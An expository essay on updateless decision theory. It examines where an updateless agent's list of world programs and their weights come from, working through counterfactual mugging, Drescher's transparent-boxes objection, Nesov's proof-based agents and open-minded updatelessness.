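# Where an updateless agent's list of world programs comes from

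## What updateless decision theory takes as given

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. A decision theory is a rule that takes what an agent believes and wants and returns what it should do. The two that philosophers mostly argue about are causal decision theory, which picks the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory, which picks the act that would be the best news about the world. In both, the agent discards the possibilities that its observations rule out and chooses based on what remains. An updateless agent instead picks the behaviour that comes out best across all the worlds it cares about, including those that its observations rule out.

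An updateless agent needs a list of worlds. In Dai's design, each world is a computer program, the list is part of the agent's code from the start, and the theory has no rule for making it. In a toy problem, whoever poses the problem also supplies the list, but nobody does this for an agent that has to act in the actual universe. Its list could come from its observations, a theory of physics, the set of all possible programs or human values, and each of these would supply something different.

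### The design

Dai asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sense data. It must return another string, Y, as its decision. Dai then asks what difference it makes if S, on input X, returns Y instead of some other string Z.

The most direct consequences of S returning Y on input X are mathematical. Any program that runs S as a subroutine on X gets Y back and continues accordingly. If a second subroutine, S′, always gives the same output as S, then programs that use S′ also run differently, even though they never call S. The link can be looser: S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. This relation, in which one computation's output determines facts about another without either causing the other, is called logical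 dependence. It explains how UDT handles predictors, since someone who predicts the agent by simulating it is running a computation that logically depends on S.

Dai moves from mathematics to the world by treating the physical universe as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. An agent with preferences about the universe then has preferences about how a certain program P runs. When it receives X, it finds the places where P calls S with that input and returns whichever output makes P run the way the agent likes best. If the agent doesn't know which program the universe is, it needs preferences about every candidate.

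That gives the full design. The agent's code contains a vector ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ of world programs that the agent cares about. Each program has possible execution histories, which are complete records of how it might run. Write E1 for a history of P1, E2 for a history of P2, and so on. A utility function U assigns a number to each vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, that is, to one way for all the programs to run. When X arrives, a component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" examines the programs and forms, for each output Y that the agent might return, a probability distribution P_Y over these vectors. For each Y the agent then computes

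Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all vectors of histories, and it returns the Y with the largest sum.

P_Y represents the agent's uncertainty about what the programs do if S returns Y, not its probability of living in P1 rather than P2. If the agent had no uncertainty about mathematics, P_Y would put probability 1 on a single vector for each Y, even with a million programs on the list. U must therefore contain whatever makes one program count for more than another.

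Tyrrell McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) restates the design as a specification of what one must supply to build such an agent: the sequence of programs, the inputs the agent might receive, the outputs it might produce, a set of possible histories for each program (so far as the agent or its writers know them), the function U, and a function M that plays the part of the mathematical intuition. The machine determines the possible inputs and outputs. M is a piece of reasoning that, given the programs, can be done better or worse, even if nobody knows the best way. But reasoning inside the formalism cannot produce the programs or U.

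McAllister adds that M does not need the programs' full source code, only enough information to put probabilities on their histories. The builder can therefore represent ignorance about a world either by listing several fully written programs or by listing one partly known program and letting M spread its probability over more histories. Some of what looks like a question about the list is only a choice between these representations, though the builder has to start from something either way.

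Dai later changed what the agent optimises. In UDT1.1, the agent first finds the best policy (a complete mapping from inputs to outputs), then looks up what that policy returns for X. This change addresses cases where the original agent can fail to coordinate with itself across different inputs, as LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains. The list of world programs plays the same role as before.

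### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed the best-known test case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would pay on tails. Paying now gains you nothing, since the coin has already landed. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. According to the LessWrong entry, causal and evidential agents refuse when Omega asks, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

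Dai turns this into a short Python program that takes the coin as its argument, and he swaps the faces, so that the request comes on heads. The agent's balance starts at 100. If the coin is heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S answers that it pays. If the coin is tails, the program runs Omega's prediction routine on S, and adds 10,000 if the routine predicts that S would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, and with utility equal to the balance, the sums are these:

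| S's answer on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Value with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The difference, 4,950, is the one Nesov found. Dai does not assume a perfect predictor. The agent has to examine the prediction routine and judge how much more likely a favourable prediction becomes if S pays. With these sums, paying is better if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point, because half of 10,000 times the increase then exceeds half of 100.

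An agent that updates on the input "heads" would set the probability of tails to zero and keep its money. Dai's agent, given the same input, leaves the tails run in the sum because what happens there depends on its answer. It can still ignore any program that never calls S with input X and does not depend logically on the answer, because such a program adds the same amount whatever the agent does (at least where U adds up a separate amount for each program).

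Updateless decision theory reproduces ordinary learning from evidence as a special case. In Dai's second example, a program draws ten balls from an urn, five red and five white, without replacement. Before each draw, it gives S the record so far and takes S's answer as the probability of red. For each draw, the agent scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Across all possible orders, the best rule is to answer with the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would give the same answers. The rule's total score is about −7.98 in any order (the logarithm of 1/252, since the colours can be arranged in 252 ways), whereas always answering 1/2 scores −10. So the agent gets the benefit of updating without revising a belief. But whoever wrote the program had already specified the five red and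 five white balls and given every order of drawing equal weight.

The mugging also takes its world programs and their weights as given. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a later LessWrong post, says that your decision affects both the heads-universe and the tails-universe "by assumption", and that the two have equal weight, also by assumption. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5s in the calculation come from, and begins with the obvious reply that Omega said the coin was fair. This reply is awkward for an updateless agent because Omega's announcement reaches the agent as part of X, and the programs and their weights were in the code before X arrived.

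### Membership, weight and valuation

The example took three things as given: which programs are on the list (membership), how much each one counts (weight), and how good each possible run is (valuation). Changing any one of them can reverse the answer, even if the other two stay the same or nearly so.

The best policy can depend on which worlds are on the list. A comment beneath Nesov's post introduces No-mega, a second being, just as reliable as Omega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega's world is on the list with weight p and the two Omega runs share the rest equally, a policy of paying gains $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing gains $10,000 × p. The agent should therefore refuse if p is above about 0.33. Some commenters objected that No-mega deserves hardly any weight because Omega has turned up and No-mega hasn't. Another pointed out that an updateless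 agent is not supposed to raise Omega's weight because Omega turned up. It still seems right that worlds with a No-mega deserved little weight from the beginning, but that is a claim about the original weights and has to be defended as one.

The agent's choice also depends on how it weights the two runs. If heads has weight w, paying is worth 10,100 × (1 − w) and refusing is worth 100, so the agent pays unless w is above 100/101, or roughly 0.99. The split therefore doesn't have to be even for the agent to pay. But an agent whose code gives heads a weight of 0.995 will keep its $100, which is the right choice by its own weights.

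The agent's choice depends on its valuation. Dai let utility equal the balance. If utility instead equals the logarithm of the balance, paying leaves the agent with nothing in the heads run and so a utility of minus infinity, which no prize in the tails run can offset. The agent therefore refuses to pay, even though the worlds and their weights are the same.

Only membership is represented separately in the formalism, by the vector of programs. Weight and valuation are both inside U, and whether they can be separated depends on the agent's preferences. Dai notes that if what the agent wants in one program is independent of what happens in the others, a probability distribution over programs and a utility function on each program's history can represent its preferences. U is then a weighted sum, w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …. For example, if an agent cares about the total amount of chocolate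 in two worlds, U splits, and the agent behaves just like one that gives each world a probability of one half. If it cares about the product of the two amounts, U does not split. Five bars in each world make a product of 25, while ten bars in one and one in the other make 10, although the total is higher. The value of another bar in the first world now depends on how many there are in the second, so the first world has no definite weight.

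Even where U does split into weights and utilities, the agent's choices don't reveal which weights and utilities it has, because halving a world's weight and doubling every utility in it leaves each decision the same. The weights can therefore be read in very different ways, two of which Dai considered in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). They might measure how real each world is, or all possible worlds might be real and the weights might measure how much one cares about each. If the weights are degrees of care, they are part of the agent's values, and one would look for their source there. If they are degrees of reality, they are facts about the worlds, and Dai worried that before we have observed anything we know nothing about the process that fixes them. He also thought it seemed arbitrary which worlds were more real.

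### Weights for a long list

With two runs, a programmer can assign each a weight of 0.5. An infinite list needs a rule for assigning weights, and that rule can't give every program the same weight, because equal positive weights add up to infinity and weights of zero add up to zero. The usual candidate is the universal prior, or Solomonoff measure, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s.

The universal prior is based on description length. The description length of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints the string. A thousand digits that run 010101… have a short description, something like "print 01 five hundred times". For a thousand digits from coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole string.

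The prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 1/2^L, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Suppose a toy language has just four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of them is the beginning of another, so a series of tosses can never spell out two at once. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. If 0 and 110 print the same string, that string has weight 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. A real language has infinitely many programs, and the weight of a string is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it.

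A rule of this kind would save the builder from entering the numbers by hand. The numbers would depend on the language, since a world that is short to describe in one language may take longer to describe in another. The rule also has no bearing on valuation, because a program's shortness is no reason to think its history is good.

### The two problems Dai left open

Dai's post names two open problems. One is uncertainty about mathematics. What S returns on X and how every program on the list behaves are mathematical facts, but the agent can't work them all out in advance. Ordinary probability theory helps little, because it assumes that anyone who knows the premises also knows everything that follows from them. The mathematical intuition stands in for a solution, and Dai calls even the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a temporary placeholder. The LessWrong entry still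 describes the area as lacking a proper formalisation. Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was really not sure whether UDT was even on the right track.

The other open problem is what Dai calls faithful translation. People have preferences about the physical universe, but U takes execution histories as input. Someone may want her children to be well, but the history of a program for the universe may be a very long record of numbers in which no entry is labeled "child". Dai claims only that if the translation is faithful, the output that is best by U is also best by the original preferences.

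A perfect mathematical intuition would solve the first problem by letting the agent work out how each listed program runs, but it would give the agent no reason to consider those programs rather than others. The second problem also assumes a list, because one cannot translate preferences into preferences about a program without having the program. *Towards a New Decision Theory* comes closest to a rule for membership when it says that an uncertain agent needs preferences for the entire set of programs that our universe may correspond to. The size of that set depends on what "may" means. Dai suggests reading it as widely as possible by default and including every mathematical structure. He concedes that this would require solving both open problems in their most general form, including how to map vague human preferences onto mathematical objects.

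## Writing the program for a single decision problem

Someone has to translate a puzzle like counterfactual mugging into programs, even though a paragraph of ordinary English describes everything that can happen in it. A comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) divides a decision theory into a procedure that translates a problem from words into a formal structure and an algorithm that takes the structure and returns a decision. Dai's formula is only the algorithm. In February 2010, Gary Drescher argued that the translation can already contain the answer.

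### The transparent boxes

The argument began with Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT. A TDT agent treats its choice as settling the output of its own decision computation and of every other computation that depends on it. When Drescher asked what "depends" meant, Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) gives a counterexample.

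Drescher's problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, the standard puzzle about making a choice that a predictor has already predicted. In the basic version with transparent boxes, you can take either the large box alone or both the large and small boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. The predictor has simulated what you would do on seeing $1 million in the large box, and has put the million there only if the simulated you took only the large box. Drescher's predictor also works out whether the i-th digit of pi is zero, where i is so large that you can only give this a probability of 0.1. It fills the large box if exactly one of two things is true: the simulated you took only the large box, or the digit is zero.

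Suppose that you badly want the digit to be zero, and that you see the million. You then know that the digit is zero if you take both boxes and isn't zero if you take one. By Yudkowsky's definition the digit depends on your choice, so a TDT agent takes both boxes to make the digit zero. This is plainly a mistake. In a reply collected in LessWrong's *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, Drescher imagines a large number of trials with different people and different digits. Those who take both boxes find a zero no more often than those who take one.

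Dai showed how UDT avoids the mistake by writing a world program for the problem. A prize of a billion dollars represents the wish for a zero. With the variables renamed, it runs as follows:

```
P:
    zero = 1 if digit i of pi is 0, otherwise 0
    pred = 1 if a simulation of S on "full" takes one box, otherwise 0
    if exactly one of zero and pred is 1:
        run S on "full"
        payout = 1,000,000, plus 1,000 if S takes both boxes
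    otherwise:
        run S on "empty"
        payout = 0, plus 1,000 if S takes both boxes
    if zero is 1, add 1,000,000,000 to the payout
```

On "empty", S should take both boxes. On "full", if S takes both, pred is 0, and the payout is $1,001,001,000 when the digit is zero and $1,000 when it isn't. If S takes one, pred is 1, and the payouts are $1,000,001,000 and $1,000,000. The digit is zero with probability 0.1, so the average payout is $100,101,000 for taking both and $100,900,100 for taking one. The billion dollars add $100 million to each average, so the wish for a zero doesn't affect the choice.

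UDT gets this right because the agent does not reason from the fact that exactly one of the two things is true, even when it receives "full". Without that fact, the agent's answer has no bearing on the digit.

### Drescher's rival program

Drescher called this elegant and then asked about the rules for writing the program. In P, S is both the code that the predictor simulates and the code that makes the choice. On what principle does the writer put the same S in both places?

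He offered another program, P1, for the ordinary transparent-boxes question, without the billion dollars. P1 differs from P in the prediction line, where the predictor simulates a separately named constant, S1. A companion program, P2, has a constant S2 that leads to the opposite prediction. When the agent considers different outputs for S in these programs, the prediction doesn't change, so taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000 whenever the large box is full.

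Suppose S1 takes one box and S2 takes both. The average payouts for S's two possible answers on "full", without the billion, are these:

| World program | S takes one box | S takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| P | 900,100 | 101,000 |
| P1 | 900,100 | 901,000 |
| P2 | 100,900 | 101,000 |

The agent should take one box if the program is P, and both if it is P1 or P2. But P returns the same figure as P1 if S takes one box, and the same figure as P2 if S takes both. So if the prediction is accurate, the programs differ only in what they would return for the answer S doesn't give.

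Drescher's objection can be set out in four premises:

1. The description in words settles what physically happens. The predictor runs a simulation and fills the box or leaves it empty, and the agent looks and chooses. P and P1 both contain this sequence.
2. The two programs agree on the payout for S's actual answer. They disagree on what the payout would have been if S had answered differently.
3. Dai's agent chooses by comparing the payouts for all its possible answers, so it needs the figures on which the programs disagree.
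4. What would have happened if the agent had chosen differently is the very thing that one-boxers and two-boxers argue about, and a decision theory is supposed to work it out.

So anyone who writes P rather than P1 has answered the question before applying the theory. Drescher agreed that P was the correct program but complained that nobody had explained why. He added that his grasp of UDT was still tentative and that he might be misreading it.

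The writer can't defend P by saying that everyone accepts its verdict. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational in the transparent-boxes case because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. Someone with this view could write P1 and consider it a faithful translation.

The objection also applies to TDT. Drescher had suggested earlier that TDT might be postulating the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent represents the world as a diagram of causes, and when it imagines a different output at one node, it also changes the nodes for other instances of the same computation. The rule for changing those other nodes needs a justification. It also has to specify which mappings between inputs and outputs make two computations the same, because different algorithms can give matching answers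 under some mapping.

### Whose job is it?

One commenter answered that the world program is part of the problem description, and that Dai had only translated into code a problem that is just as strange in English. Drescher replied that several programs might be faithful translations of one description and still lead to different choices. The commenter responded that either the translations return the same result for every combination of inputs or the problem is underspecified. A theory that uses only the world program's inputs and outputs will give the same answer for all equivalent translations, and it can't be blamed when the problem is underspecified.

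By this test the transparent-boxes problem is underspecified, since P and P1 return different results for some of S's outputs. Drescher answered that the problem specifies the physical situation completely and omits only what would follow from a choice the agent doesn't make. In his view, a decision theory should take the physical structure as input and produce those consequences.

Drescher seems right about this. If the person posing the problem has to add that the prediction would have been different had the agent chosen differently, she has told the agent to take one box. A theory that always needs such a clause doesn't help solve Newcomb's problem.

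A later comment raises a more serious objection to P1. If S1 must equal S, and S1 is a fixed part of the world, then S is fixed too and the player has no choice to make. If S1 may differ from S, the predictor is simulating somebody else, so the player should take both boxes. The commenter traced the confusion to Dai's notation and thought that P should take S as its argument, because S is what the player controls.

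Dai, though, had already told Drescher that S is not a variable. It is a constant, the particular code that implements UDT. This reading removes much of the disagreement. If S1 is the same code as S, then P and P1 become the same text once one writes the code out in place of the names, and a difference in names is no reason to choose differently. What remains is to say how an agent should reason when its own code occurs in several places in a program that is already fixed. (For a real agent, Dai's answer was that it would care about all possible programs and use its inputs to find the ones it is in.)

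Even an exact match between S1 and S may not settle which occurrences the agent should treat as its own. In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a more recent LessWrong post, the predictor draws a program at random from an enormous finite set and runs it. Before the draw, a program that does the opposite of yours is as likely to come up as yours is, so you would treat the simulated program as fixed, as in P1. If you then learn that the draw picked exactly your program, you would want to treat it as yourself, as in P. An updateless agent is supposed to choose as it would before the draw, so here it has a reason to follow P1 even though the two programs are identical.

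### A world program without inputs

A few months after Drescher's post, Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, and Vladimir Nesov worked out how an agent might find the occurrences for itself. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) uses Slepnev's model of the original Newcomb problem, in which the large box is opaque. An output of 1 means taking the large box and 2 means taking both:

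```
world():
    large = 0 if agent() is 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    small = 1,000
    return large, plus small if agent() is 2
```

Neither world() nor agent() takes any input. If we replace each call to agent() with the agent's code, we get a single program with no free variables, so its value is mathematically determined.

An agent can control a program's value through its own output, although Nesov notes that it usually can't prove either one in advance. If the agent returns 1, it makes the statement "agent() is 1" true, along with everything that follows from that statement. So the agent can look for statements of the form "if my output is a, the result is u" and return the output with the best result.

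Nesov next changes the program so that the predictor runs agent2(), which gives the same output as agent() but may look nothing like it. He calls the new program world2(). It has the same form as P1, with one name for the chooser and another for the predictor's model. An agent that searched the text for its own name or its own code would find only the place where it chooses, and it would take both boxes. Nesov's agent searches for proofs instead:

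1. From the two pieces of code, it establishes that agent2() and agent() have the same output.
2. It supposes that agent() is 1. Then agent2() is 1, the large box holds $1,000,000, and the small box adds nothing, so world2() is 1,000,000.
3. It supposes that agent() is 2. Then agent2() is 2, the large box is empty, and the small box adds $1,000, so world2() is 1,000.
4. It compares the two results and returns 1.

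Nesov calls the pair of statements from steps 2 and 3 a "moral argument" for returning 1. The agent needs no further axiom to get from the argument to the action, because it is programmed to act on such proofs.

A third version, world3(), takes the agent's action as an argument while the predictor still runs agent2() inside. This is close to what Dai's critic had asked for, but Nesov thinks it makes things worse because it emphasizes one way the choice affects the payout over the other, though both matter equally. He proposes replacing the argument with the agent's code, ignoring where that code was inserted, and deriving all the dependencies again from the complete program.

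The method is awkward because, in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the agent proved "if agent() is 1, world2() is 0" before anything better. It would take both boxes, and the statement would then be true because the agent never returned 1. Nesov points out that if the agent also proved that the same action gives 1,000,000, the two proofs would together show that the agent doesn't return 1, which it normally can't prove about itself.

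The discussion beneath his post mentions the "chicken" rule, which guarantees this. If the agent ever proves that it won't perform some action, it immediately performs that action. A logic that proves only truths can therefore never contain such a proof. So in world2(), where the correct statement about returning 1 has a proof, the misleading one can't have one.

Nesov credits *Towards a New Decision Theory* with the first scheme in which an agent infers its own dependencies, although that scheme relied on an unspecified mathematical intuition to infer them. Slepnev wrote an explicit algorithm and showed that it could find the necessary proofs in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays.

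### What the agent still has to be given

This largely answers Drescher's objection, because the agent no longer relies on the names the writer chose. If S1 computes the same thing as S, the agent can in principle prove it and take one box, but if S1 belongs to a stranger, no such proof exists and the agent takes both. The agent now gets the figures for the answer it doesn't give from proofs about a single program, so the writer of P doesn't have to supply them by hand.

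The proofs this derivation needs may take far too long to find in a complicated world. A commenter under Nesov's post suggested that an agent in such a world would need some system of uncertain proofs. Provable dependence may also be the wrong kind of dependence. In April 2010 Drescher posed a problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent simulates the predictor, learns the prediction as a settled fact, and takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the large box empty, so the more powerful agent does worse. One defence of UDT is that this predictor doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher replied that this is true in UDT's sense of "depend", but that UDT's use of this sense is no reason to think it the right one.

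Even an agent with perfect proofs needs someone to supply the source code of the world. Suppose the writer looks into the large box, finds it empty, and writes "large = 0" in place of the line about the predictor. The agent correctly proves from this program that taking only the large box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000. It takes both and receives $1,000, which matches the program. If the predictor foresaw this, the large box was indeed empty, so the outcome won't reveal any mistake. If the writer had kept the line about the predictor, the same agent would have taken only the large box and received $1,000,000.

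It is natural to say that the writer should have included the whole history of how the box came to be empty. That is correct, but it is an instruction to the writer, and the agent can't follow it by proving things about the text it already has. When a reader of Nesov's post asked whether the agent should receive the world's source code as an argument, the answer was that it takes no arguments and "just knows the world program it's working with." (Nesov went on to treat that program as part of the agent's preferences.)

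The same gap appeared in a 2018 LessWrong discussion. One participant thought that such puzzles needed no theory of choice, because one could list the possible worlds that fit the description and see in which the agent does best. Another replied that this might well work, but that formally specifying how to get from the description to the list was an open problem.

His opponent's first example was a counterfactual mugging that uses the thousandth digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that has calculated the digit knows that one of the two worlds is impossible, but it still has to list that world and say what happens there. This is like describing a world in which 1 + 1 = 3. One line of reasoning gives 2 = 3, while another starts from 1 = 3 − 1 and gives 2 = 4, so what is true in that world depends on the order of the inferences.

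The second example was a game for two players who each pick 0 or 1. The first player receives nine times the second's number, minus his own, and the second receives ten times the first's number, minus her own. If each player lists worlds by simulating the other, neither finishes, because the first simulates the second, who simulates the first, and so on. The defender of listing answered that the players can list worlds without simulating, since there are only four outcomes, worth 0, 9, −1 and 8 to the first player. His critic called these worlds "low-fidelity" because they leave out the worlds that the other player is listing. The four outcomes are enough to make a payoff table, but without code, neither player could derive from it whether the other's choice depends on his or her own.

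## What observations can and cannot supply

People usually learn what sort of world they live in by observing it, so observation is the obvious place to look for the source of an updateless agent's list. A Bayesian learning this way starts with several hypotheses and a probability for each. After each observation, she multiplies each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After many observations, the hypotheses that predict well usually have most of the probability.

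An updateless agent learns from its input X which of the listed programs call it with X, and therefore where its answer has an effect. It does not use X to add programs to the list or change their weights. In UDT1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy before it looks at X, by what McAllister calls "a calculation that does not depend on any input."

### Using an input to find the right programs

Suppose the list has three programs, and the agent must choose between the outputs Y and Z:

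| Program | Weight | Calls S with X? | Value if S returns Y | Value if S returns Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.6 | Yes | 10 | 4 |
| P2 | 0.3 | Yes | 0 | 15 |
| P3 | 0.1 | No | Same for both | Same for both |

Leaving P3 aside, Y is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.0, and Z is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.9. P3 adds the same amount to both, so the agent returns Z. A Bayesian would set P3's probability to zero and divide the other two by 0.9, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. She would then value Y at about 6.67 and Z at about 7.67. Dividing both totals by the same number can't change which is larger, so the agent can skip this step, as *Towards a New Decision Theory* points out.

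In a problem like this, evidence is as useful to the updateless agent as it is to the Bayesian. The two can choose differently, as they did in counterfactual mugging, when a program that doesn't produce X still depends on the answer to X. Suppose P3 contains someone who predicts what S would return on X and pays 20 if the answer is Y. This adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to Y's total, so Y now wins by 8.0 to 6.9. The Bayesian has dropped P3, so it still picks Z. The updateless agent counts P3 at its full weight of 0.1, even if X contains a lifetime of evidence against P3.

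Testimony is no different, since whatever Omega says about a puzzle reaches the agent as part of X. It can help the agent recognise which program it is running inside, but only if that program is already on the list. (The agent must also be able to tell where a program calls it, which is much harder if the program describes particles than if it contains a line with the agent's name.)

### A program that nobody listed

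Suppose that the actual world is a fourth program, P4, which isn't on the list but fits everything the agent has observed. In P4, returning Y has a value of 0 and returning Z has a value of −1,000. The agent still considers only its original three programs, so it returns Z, which totals 6.9 to Y's 6.0. If the builder had listed P4 with a weight of just 0.001, Z's total would have dropped by 1, to 5.9, and the agent would have returned Y.

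A Bayesian who had never thought of P4 would make the same mistake, since a probability of zero stays at zero whatever she multiplies it by. UDT has the further weakness that it never changes the weights of the programs on its list.

In the extreme case, no listed program produces the input the agent receives, and none depends logically on the agent's answer. The probability of each possible history is then the same whatever the agent returns, so all the outputs tie for the highest expected utility. The agent might return whichever output comes first in the alphabet, and this doesn't count as an error under the theory.

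A sensible programmer would tell the agent to stop and ask for help when all its options tie. But this instruction comes from the programmer, not from UDT, and it wouldn't help with P4, where the agent's calculation gives a definite but disastrous answer.

### When to stop admitting evidence

Although the agent can't use its own observations to make the list, its builder can use what she knows about physics and history, and it would be strange to require her to ignore it. But it is hard to say when she must stop collecting evidence. This question doesn't arise for a causal or evidential agent, which needs only its current beliefs.

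In the discussion beneath his original post, Dai tried out a rule under which the agent does what its creator would want. For each input, the agent returns the output its creator would have listed, given enough time and computing power to write a table of the best output for every possible input. The table would reflect the creator's beliefs and preferences at the time of coding. Such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging, because a creator who thinks Omega might turn up does better on average with an agent that pays.

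A commenter asked what happens if Omega tossed the coin before the creator began coding. Dai answered that this changes nothing if the creator doesn't know about it. She still thinks that Omega is unlikely to be playing the game, and that if it is, heads and tails are equally likely. The commenter then supposed that Omega had also made its prediction before the coding began. A creator who reasons causally would think her code can't affect the prediction, so she would build an agent that refuses. Dai accepted this. Under his rule, the agent inherits the creator's decision theory along with her beliefs.

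The timing matters even more if the creator has seen how the coin landed. Suppose Omega tosses it on Monday. A creator who writes the list on Sunday gives each side a weight of 0.5. Under those weights, paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, so her agent pays. A creator who waits until Tuesday reads in the newspaper that the coin fell on the losing side. If she gives that side a weight of 1, her agent keeps its $100. But an agent built this way would also refuse in Omega's simulation, so it would have received nothing if the coin had fallen the other way.

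If the builder writes the list on Sunday, it may leave out programs she learns of later. Suppose she also first hears of P4 on Tuesday. Sunday's list doesn't include P4, so an agent using that list will return Z and lose 1,000. An early cut-off keeps the benefits of not updating, but the builder has to write the list knowing almost nothing. She can use the evidence if she waits, but the agent then gives up every bargain that depended on facts she already knew.

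The same commenter suspected that even the builder's own beliefs might come too late. If another agent had created her, perhaps her AI should use that agent's beliefs, even where hers differed. He couldn't turn this suspicion into a claim that someone could prove or refute. For a human builder, it is hard to see where the regress would stop before reaching beliefs based on no evidence at all. Another participant objected to giving the creator this role, because a human creator runs on a brain, not a decision theory, and what her brain was doing is no standard for a good design.

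The builder could also try to sort facts by kind, admitting the laws of physics but keeping out the results of coin tosses. But a bargain can depend on any fact, including a digit of pi, and she doesn't know in advance which facts will matter. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes the choice as whether to let a future action depend on a given piece of information. He explains that an updateless agent has used its initial prior to judge whether it would gain from letting its later actions depend on what it learns, and for almost all actions it has decided against doing so.

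That judgment is only as good as the initial prior. The prior can include the idea that the world is complicated and that the prior leaves a lot out. A commenter on Soto's post, *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, grants that this helps but replies that "eventually your prior needs to end," and thinks it ends well before one knows enough to commit to anything forever.

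### Caring about every world, or following a rule

McAllister contrasted two ways of picturing a UDT agent in 2010, and they suggest different attitudes to old weights. In the usual picture, the agent cares about every listed world in proportion to how probable that world seemed to the builders when they wrote the code. It never comes to care more about the world that turns out to be actual. (After criticism from Nesov, McAllister limited this to agents whose utility function splits into weights and separate utilities.)

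In McAllister's alternative, the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its present act is right. An act is right if it scores highest on a fixed function that the builders put into the code. This makes the agent a kind of deontologist, someone who judges acts by a rule and not by their results.

In the usual picture, an agent that has just handed Omega its $100 is glad to have helped a world in which the coin fell the other way. In McAllister's picture, the agent believes that what it has learned rules out any such world, and it is content because it did the right thing. McAllister concludes that nobody can truly mug such an agent. If Omega demanded utility instead of dollars, the agent could not lose any by complying, since doing the right thing already gives it all the utility it wants.

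A commenter objected that one could describe any possible agent this way, so the description explains nothing about UDT in particular. McAllister agreed that it doesn't help explain UDT as a decision theory. He meant it as a way to imagine what it might be like to be such an agent.

The alternative picture makes it easier to see why evidence can't repair the list, because it separates the agent's beliefs from the numbers in its rule. The agent may be firmly convinced that it lives in P4 and still follow a rule that leaves P4 out. If the numbers are anybody's beliefs, they are the builder's. She wants good results from the agent she is about to switch on and has only her present probabilities to work with. This correctly makes the builder responsible for the cut-off, though it otherwise seems only to restate the problem.

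### Becoming aware of a new possibility

When the builder hears of P4 on Tuesday, she begins to consider a possibility that she had never entertained. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, calls this a growth of awareness and distinguishes it from a growth of evidence, such as learning whether a hypothesis she already had is true. Philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence, but Pettigrew thinks that they have no satisfactory one for new awareness.

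Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a new possibility. They worry that early AI systems might commit hastily, because whoever commits first in a conflict often has the advantage. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it is now aware of, and follows the plan that is best by that prior.

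Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will dare regardless, and dares if he foresees that she will give way. A crazy predictor always dares. These are the results for Alice:

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
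|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Dare only if he swerves | −1 | −1 |

If Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, she will choose to dare always. Then she sees her opponent dare, which should be impossible in the game as she understands it. Suppose this makes her think of crazy predictors. A closed-minded Alice still dares, and crashes if he is crazy. An open-minded Alice revises her prior. If she decides she should have given the crazy type a probability of 0.5, then always daring had an expected value of −5 and giving way had one of −1, so she swerves.

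An Alice who updated in the ordinary way on what she saw would swerve whatever her prior, because she loses 10 in a crash and only 1 by swerving. By contrast, if the open-minded Alice decides that the crazy type should have had a prior probability of only 0.05, she values always daring at −0.5 and dares even with his car coming at her. She switches to swerving at a probability of 0.1.

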